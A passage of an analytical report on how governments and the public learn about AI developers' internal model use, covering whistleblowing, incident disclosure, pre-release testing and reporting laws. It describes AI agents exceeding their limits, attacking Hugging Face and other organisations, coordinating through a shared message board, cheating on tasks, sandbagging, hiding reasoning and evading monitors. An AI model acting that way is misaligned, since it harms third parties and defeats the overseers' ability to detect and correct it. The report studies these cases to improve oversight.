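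Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending on 5 November 2026, although he had tried in late September to fast-track it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Another federal proposal could weaken the state law, SB 53. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package before the House would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rights would survive depends on the package's final wording.

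### "If something serious were happening, someone would say so"

The argument that employees will expose serious problems has some force, since thousands of people work at these companies and many of them spoke out in the autumn of 2026. But a problem becomes public this way only if someone knows about it, recognises it as serious, is willing to talk and reaches a person who can publicise it.

Suppose *n* people know of a serious problem, and each has an independent probability *q* of speaking publicly within a year. The probability that all stay silent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, this is 90% for ten people and 13% for 200. After a year of silence, an outsider who initially put the chance of such a problem at 10% should lower it to about 9% if ten people would know, and to 1.5% if 200 would. Silence is therefore fairly reassuring about problems that hundreds of employees would notice, but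 almost no evidence against problems that only a small team would notice.

Companies deliberately limit what each employee knows. Model designs are among their most closely guarded secrets, and Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR, except about model architectures. The three researchers OpenAI fired had been raising concerns about architectures, since a new one could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Sometimes nobody at the company knows about a problem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, refers to OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

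People's decisions to speak are also not independent, because a round of dismissals can frighten everyone at once. If there is an even chance that fear keeps all 200 people quiet, the probability that nobody speaks rises from 13% to 57%, and the outsider's estimate falls only from 10% to about 6%.

Shareholdings also affect all employees at once. Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, and IBTimes UK, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day of the Axios article. The article may not have caused the fall, but employees who hold shares can see that a public warning might cost them money. The listing also gives employees another legal route, because US securities law protects staff of listed companies who report that investors have been misled.

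Employees may also raise concerns inside a company without outsiders hearing about them. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from House Democrats that cites the New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention the warnings. The employees may have broken no rule by raising the matter internally, and it may have been legal for the executives to carry on.

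Investigators can sometimes get information that no employee has volunteered. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026. In a complaint filed the next month, the state said OpenAI had told it that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). These are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case.

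## Incidents that reached people outside the company

An accident can expose internal use that nobody meant to disclose. If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation has its own logs and reasons to go public. The developer then has to explain which model did it, what the model was supposed to be doing and why nobody stopped it. In the summer of 2026, the public learned this way about a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and about tests in which the company launched tens of thousands of agents.

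### Who knew, and when

The table gives the main cases from 2026. Dashes mark gaps in the chronology.

| Case | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Mid-September | September | OpenAI, to the government |
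| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | — | — | September | — |
| Unreleased OpenAI model posts to GitHub | By about 11 May | — | No clear victim | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic, to the police |

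The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Australian dates come from UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. The agent in the Australian case reached data from the government agency Services Australia and three other systems, apparently without obtaining personal data. Anthropic's three breaches also involved an unreleased model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

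The next table gives the delays. Each is counted from the first event, except for the Hugging Face attack, which is counted from its end. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Case | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party | Event to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days | Same day | 3 days (attack), 8 days (OpenAI's role) |
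| Australian portal | 1–3 months | 2–6 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Anthropic's three organisations | — | — | 3–4 months |
| Gemini | — | — | 3–5 months |
| GitHub post | — | — | At least 10 weeks |
| Visa applications | 4–5 months | 1–3 weeks | 4–5 months |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim noticed it. Victims can easily miss an agent's actions when nothing breaks. When an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip, a spam filter caught it before any investigator saw it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and nine days to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline for telling victims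 would shorten only the second. Hoefer (2026) also argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that cases like this involve several separate timelines.

Victims who notice an attack may not know who was behind it. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of free software, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later tied it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

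### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

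OpenAI might have discovered what had happened from its own alert, without any help. But the attack was already public by then, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part, and Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI's account is much stronger evidence than an ordinary self-report, because a company in that position can't safely deny the main facts.

California's complaint cites a claim that OpenAI learned of the problem from Hugging Face. The technical report gives OpenAI's own alert a larger role and describes several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these warnings and failed to act on them.

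In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages through a shared software service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw one of them using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI shut it down, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

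Some people at OpenAI knew that its agents were escaping their limits before anyone at Hugging Face did. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the agents' messages were. Outsiders know about these events only because the later attack prompted OpenAI to publish a history of them.

### What the August reports revealed

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. The report was 37 pages long and the analysis 91 (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders learned far more about OpenAI's unreleased models from these two documents than from the company's first statement.

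In July, OpenAI had referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". The phrase, quoted by Transformer, suggested that customers would eventually get the model. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the main model "internal-only" and said it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The technical report added that OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, and that only a small number of staff used it. It also said that OpenAI had never intended to release the model, which meant that outsiders would not have had a public version to study.

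The technical report also disclosed a second unreleased model, related to GPT-6 Astra but with different post-training. Agents running on it had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but the company later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. If a developer can miss a version during an emergency, outsiders shouldn't assume that its ordinary list of internal models is complete.

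*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking tests, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

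The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They first worked from about 285 transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this material was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This check makes their figures for the board much more convincing than a statement from OpenAI alone would have been.

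The investigation had important limits, though. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the May events, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and the company's response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

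The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. These agents made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the analysis gave a misleading account of what other agents had done, including some that ran on the same model. The records could also have been altered, because agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

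Only Hugging Face's evidence came from outside OpenAI. In Fortune's July 2026 account of the attack, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supports OpenAI's claim that the agents were trying to pass a test, though Hugging Face's logs can't show how OpenAI trained them. According to The Decoder, METR would want to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour to investigate the causes properly.

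### Incidents without an outside witness

If the agents had taken over OpenAI's research systems in July but never reached Hugging Face, no other company would have had any logs, and OpenAI could have repaired its systems without telling the public. It had already done so on 5 July. It told the developer of the affected software the next day, but the public learned of the takeover only from the August report.

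Known incidents are a poor sample of all incidents because they overrepresent agents with internet access and actions that disrupt someone else's work. An agent that falsified an experiment or weakened a safety test inside the company could do more lasting damage without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders who judged the dangers of internal use only from known incidents would overestimate the risk of hacking and underestimate the risk of sabotaged research.

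If outsiders and the developer search for incidents separately, we can sometimes estimate how many both have missed. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds 20 incidents that affected other organisations, those organisations find 10, and four incidents appear on both lists. The organisations found four of Larkfield's 20, or a fifth. If their 10 incidents are also a fifth of all incidents, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 26 of these, so both searches missed the other 24.

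This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally likely to be found in each. Conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total would probably be above 50. The method doesn't work for incidents inside Larkfield's own systems, because outsiders have no chance of finding them.

### Why a count is not a rate

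Even a complete list of a company's reported incidents wouldn't show how often its models misbehave. The expected number of reports is

reports = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose Larkfield reports 12 incidents and a rival reports three, and both disclose every incident they detect. Larkfield ran 6 million agent sessions and detects 80% of incidents, so it had about 15, or 2.5 per million sessions. The rival ran 500,000 sessions and detects 10% of incidents, so it had about 30, or 60 per million. The rival's incident rate is 24 times Larkfield's, even though it reported a quarter as many incidents.

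California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is alarming if it covers a few hundred tests, but much less so if it covers millions. The figure also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. The state may be able to obtain the number of tests in court, but the public can't calculate a rate without that number.

The Hugging Face case is unusual because outsiders have a rough number of runs. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 99,000, then between 0.7% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. Among the agents that used the message board, about 58% joined. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent would attack someone on its own, because the agents recruited each other. A regulator could also count the whole attack as one incident.

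The rate wouldn't apply to ordinary office work either. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that it was usually agents with impossible tasks that started looking for ways to cheat. An agent with an achievable task and working safeguards would probably behave better, but we can't tell from these figures how much better.

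### When more reports are good news

A rise in reported incidents might mean that companies have become better at finding them and more willing to disclose them. Anthropic's October disclosures are the best evidence of this. Its models had submitted the visa applications in May and August and the police tip in July, but Anthropic discovered these cases in late September. The burst of news in October therefore reflects when Anthropic found the incidents, not a sudden change in its models' behavior. Both cases might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not disclosed them and told the agencies involved, since the police had already dismissed the tip as spam and the State Department had processed none of the applications.

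Better detection explains the Hugging Face case less well, since OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks and the victim went public first. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited at least two weeks after discovering the incident before telling the government. Researchers outside the company made the connection to the RubyGems attack. Models also became much better at hacking during 2026 and developers ran more of them, so there is good reason to expect a real increase in incidents.

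Both incidents and detection probably increased. Over the next year, two useful signs of better monitoring would be developers finding a growing share of incidents before the victims do and a shorter gap between an incident and its discovery. If that gap stayed at two or three months while reports multiplied, better monitoring would be a weak explanation for the increase.

### What US law required

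A Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Several general laws could apply once harm occurred:

- Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.
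- Federal rules add duties in some industries, such as healthcare and finance.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety, for instance by concealing known weaknesses.

These laws don't cover the 2026 cases well. OpenAI was privately held in July, so the four-day rule didn't apply to it. Even for a listed developer, the deadline starts only when the company decides the incident matters to investors, and a break-in at another firm may cost the developer little. Privacy laws depend on whose data an agent takes, and an agent can take over research systems without touching personal data. State laws on frontier AI have their own incident rules, but one specialist quoted by Transformer thought even the Hugging Face attack seemingly fell outside them.

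The federal government changed its position in October, after Anthropic's disclosures. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and an FTC spokesman called this "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). But the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). About a week later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The demand therefore looks like strong political pressure rather than a settled legal duty.

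On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for developers, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer points out that this definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for sharing information about them. If developers followed these practices, the government would hear about many incidents that nobody outside the company witnessed, though the public might not.

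Companies might report less if each report could be used against them. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced on 1 October, would expose developers to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack something. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps prevent the next incident. A news item from the software vendor Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, claims that the task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, but this needs better confirmation.

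On 3 December, companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February, 120 days after Trump created it.

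## What testing before release tells governments and evaluators

Pre-deployment testing can warn outsiders about a problem before it causes an incident. A government institute or private evaluator examines a model shortly before its public release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private ones include METR and Apollo Research. These testers can try things that customers can't, but almost all of this work concerns a model that is about to be released, not how the developer's staff have already been using it.

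### Who gets which version, and on what terms

Developers mostly give testers access voluntarily, so they have a large say in which version testers get and when. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered a survey about these arrangements in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). All five said they had commissioned outside tests of their most capable public model at the time.

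OpenAI gave testers early snapshots and near-final versions of GPT-5. UK AISI and CAISI both tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. UK AISI also received prototypes of the safeguards, the design of OpenAI's monitoring system, the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI's policy on biological content. With this material, the institute could look for weaknesses directly instead of guessing, as an attacker would have to.

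Testers often want some safeguards switched off, because when a filter blocks a dangerous answer, they can't see whether the model could have given it. Google DeepMind removed the filters relevant to each tester's field, and OpenAI gave some testers a helpful-only version. No company in the survey reported letting testers retrain the model or inspect its internals. OpenAI's longest period of continuous access was more than two weeks, while the other companies that answered reported periods ranging from more than three weeks to more than five. Some companies kept no record of what evaluators asked, which protects the evaluators' methods and makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions.

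It also matters whether testers can read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI let METR (2026) read this text in full when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The cheating made Sol's time horizon almost impossible to measure. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores.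 OpenAI had supplied those scores, so even an outside evaluation can depend on a company's own figures.

Developers usually have some control over publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may freely publish their own tests of a released model, but need its approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what goes into their own system cards or technical reports. Z.ai let evaluators publish without approval, which the Future of Life Institute praised as a step towards external oversight.

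OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's Sol evaluation. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a developer, but it depends on developers for early access to their models and free use of them.

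### Does a government test cover internal use?

It is tempting to assume that if a government tested a model, it also checked the developer's internal use. That would follow only if:

1. staff use the version that the government tested,
2. the tests finish before most staff get the model,
3. the tests include the tools and permissions that the model has inside the company, and
4. the results reach people who can act on them.

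Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had released the same version that went through their final safety evaluations. The survey didn't cover whether staff had been using that version. Staff may have spent weeks using earlier snapshots, and nearly all of the significant incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions.

A model the company never plans to release may get no pre-release test. METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. Most of those agents ran on an internal-only model, which no evaluation of Sol would have covered.

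The survey asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, which it defined as many teams having access for normal use. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI answered that its outside tests finished after that deployment. xAI appears to have answered that its outside tests came before it. Z.ai appears to have answered that its outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness came before it, but not necessarily the others. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have answered.

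By OpenAI's own account, then, the second condition was not met in its case. The answer is believable because it is unflattering. But it covers only one model in 2025, and it is somewhat unclear which models the other companies were answering about. The published results list Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, while the form Anthropic filled in, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), lists the older Claude 4 Opus.

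OpenAI's practice has since changed, at least for its strongest models. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that the company assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, not after. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described new alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more staff could use it as a coding agent. This is an improvement, but OpenAI's account of the process doesn't mention outside testers.

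In its 2025 essay on the dangers of models before release, METR notes that testing before sale is standard for products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. METR compares powerful AI to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong security long before anyone outside could use the results. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but it wants developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

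UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. OpenAI's staff can connect a model to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A cyber range doesn't reproduce that environment or the people who might notice something odd.

OpenAI can test its models under more realistic conditions. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI ran the simulation itself. The same system card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. The monitors may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain part of the drop in flags. But OpenAI found this evasion mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade, so better behaviour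 probably explains at least some of the drop.

Internal use also involves far more sessions than a test. Suppose an evaluator runs a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, 200 times and sees no attempt to escape its limits. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If Larkfield's staff start a million sessions a month, that rate would mean 15,000 attempts a month. A clean test can therefore rule out common misbehaviour but can't show that a model is safe over a million sessions.

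The Future of Life Institute also asked whether each company had a written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model was never released. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Anthropic said it would notify the US government when a model required safeguards at or above ASL-3, one of the stricter levels in its safety policy. In 2026 the Institute still recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

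Results can also come late. Google DeepMind told the Institute that its testers delivered interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards, so some findings arrived after customers had started using the model.

### What outside testers learned about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking under the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the evidence, including an attack the model built that started with a web page file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

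Plushcap's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of a post by the security company Socket, says independent evaluators found that Astra could solve harder hacking challenges than Sol but couldn't break into fully hardened targets in some tests. This is useful to a government planning its defences because it suggests which systems most urgently need protection.

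On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for pre-release Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task's limits. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking.

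OpenAI's launch announcement gave the opposite impression. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the announcement said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. The announcement left out the unfavourable independent findings, though OpenAI included them in the longer system card.

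Both sets of figures can be right, because the tests differed. A stronger model may also complete an attack that a weaker one attempts and fails. For example, if both models attempted the attack in 40% of UK AISI's runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they would complete it in about 29% and 6% of runs. The gap in completed attacks therefore doesn't prove that Astra was more willing to break the rules, though it was clearly more dangerous when it did break them. UK AISI's results also show why OpenAI's 0% shouldn't reassure anyone about other kinds of task.

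Outsiders learned much less about Astra's use inside OpenAI. A simulated attack can't show how many staff were using the model, when they started or what systems it could reach. The tests also couldn't show whether OpenAI's internal monitor would have stopped such an attack. OpenAI says the monitor covers every use of Astra that involves tools, and that it pages a person who can halt the work, but this is a self-report.

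The system card contains one clue about timing. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and paused work with Astra models that didn't comply, so some of that work must have started under weaker safeguards. A related model with different post-training was already running on 19 July, more than six weeks before Astra's release.

Testing can itself be dangerous. UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July, and in ten of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took the rest, in configurations that customers can't buy. OpenAI says the institute had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.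 Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could use the internet for, which UK AISI considers a possible cause.

An incident rate of 8% under those conditions doesn't apply to customers, who get the model with its filters on. It might be more relevant to internal use, where a developer may also run a model without some filters, but outsiders would have to know which filters were off to judge that.

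### Why METR asked OpenAI for assurances

METR had encountered the limits of outside testing a year earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5 to find out whether the model, or one soon after it, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognised that it was being tested might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

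METR had another AI system review GPT-5's chain of thought. The review caught many cases of cheating and, according to METR, helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. But this method works only if the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. An evaluator who can only send the model questions cannot reliably find out how the developer trained it.

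Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's model is sandbagging. If Larkfield left the model's reasoning alone, that reasoning would reveal sandbagging 90% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If Larkfield trained the model to hide thoughts about sandbagging, and its reasoning now reveals sandbagging only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. The evaluator has the same transcripts in both cases, and only Larkfield knows how it trained the model and therefore which figure applies.

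METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that METR couldn't observe. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5's abilities and its review of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

These answers were still self-reports. They were probably more reliable than a typical blog post, because OpenAI was answering specific questions from people who understood the subject, and a false answer could have ended the relationship. But METR couldn't check the answers independently, and the public couldn't read all of them. Sato, of METR, said the published evaluation left out the checklist's exact wording, some of its details, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

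When METR tested Sol in 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a similar questionnaire and reported incidents from internal use. METR found this reassuring because Sol's faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggested that its monitoring would also catch something worse.

The Hugging Face attack began 15 days after METR published this assessment, even though OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs. METR mentioned incidents where a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, but didn't say whether OpenAI had told it about the messages agents had been leaving each other since May. Either way, the attack weakens METR's argument, because a company can detect warning signs and still fail to act on them, and an evaluator who is told only what the company detected can't judge how it responded.

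METR wrote at the time that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models could have learned to evade the monitors. An evaluator can't check for this with a traditional test before release, because checking "requires deep access to internal systems". METR and others have since tried assessments that aren't tied to a release.

### Washington's 30 days

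On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It invites developers to submit their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials are to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

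Participation is voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme to the mandatory requirement that Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), he had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May 2026 but pulled back because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness.

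Lawyers and journalists count the 30 days differently. PPC Land counts back from public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* counts back from the date the developer first shares the model with trusted partners, which is usually earlier. If partners get the model a month before the public does, the government could see it two months before release under Fenwick's reading and one month before under PPC Land's.

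Neither version guarantees that the government sees a model before the developer's staff do. For Mythos Preview, a 30-day window before the announcement to partners on 7 April would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after staff started using the model. With a release lag of two months, staff would have the model about a month before the government. And if a developer never intended to share a model with anyone, there would be no release date to count back from.

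Within weeks, the government was making decisions without a finished framework. Days after Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN) reports that OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Companies weren't sure who was in charge, because the order came from the Commerce Department and the request came from the White House.

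The request applied to OpenAI's customers and, as CNN described it, didn't stop OpenAI's own staff from using GPT-5.6. A government that delays a release without restricting internal use lengthens the release lag, so the public knows less about what the company's staff are using. The delay may still be worthwhile if the model would help criminals, but it doesn't reduce the risks of internal use.

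Officials have since settled the individual cases more clearly than the general rules. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, as the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* noted, and GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, says the US government was among Astra's first testers and helped write the rules for access to the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the government now gets early access to at least some important models, but it doesn't establish that the 30-day process works as the order intended, or that officials ask about internal use when they test a model.

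### What governments learn and what the public learns

Governments can learn much that the public can't. UK AISI saw the design of OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5. To learn about pre-release tests, the public had to rely on OpenAI's system card and on reports OpenAI had reviewed, such as METR's. The US benchmarking process is classified, so the public may never find out which models the US government considers dangerous enough to review. Some of this secrecy is justified, particularly about how monitors work.

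Withholding information about the test itself is harder to justify. A developer would give attackers little help by revealing when staff got a model, when outside testers got it, and which safeguards were off. With these details, the public could judge whether the testing happened early enough to reveal anything about internal use.

The public also tends to learn things later. On the day of release, OpenAI's system card described independent findings about Astra's conduct, but UK AISI published its own post 25 days later. Other governments can also learn late. PPC Land reports that on 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, 97 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

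## Reports required by law

The law can require developers to report on models that no customer will ever use, whereas testing before release mostly depends on developers agreeing to it. To judge a required report, an outsider needs to know what triggers it, what it must contain, who receives it, when it is due and what the developer risks by not sending it.

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the EU's AI Act all require reports from the largest developers. The EU also has a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act.

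| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger for regular report | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Placing a model on the market |
| Content | Summary | Summary | Summary | Detailed report on the model, including its uses |
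| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | European AI Office |
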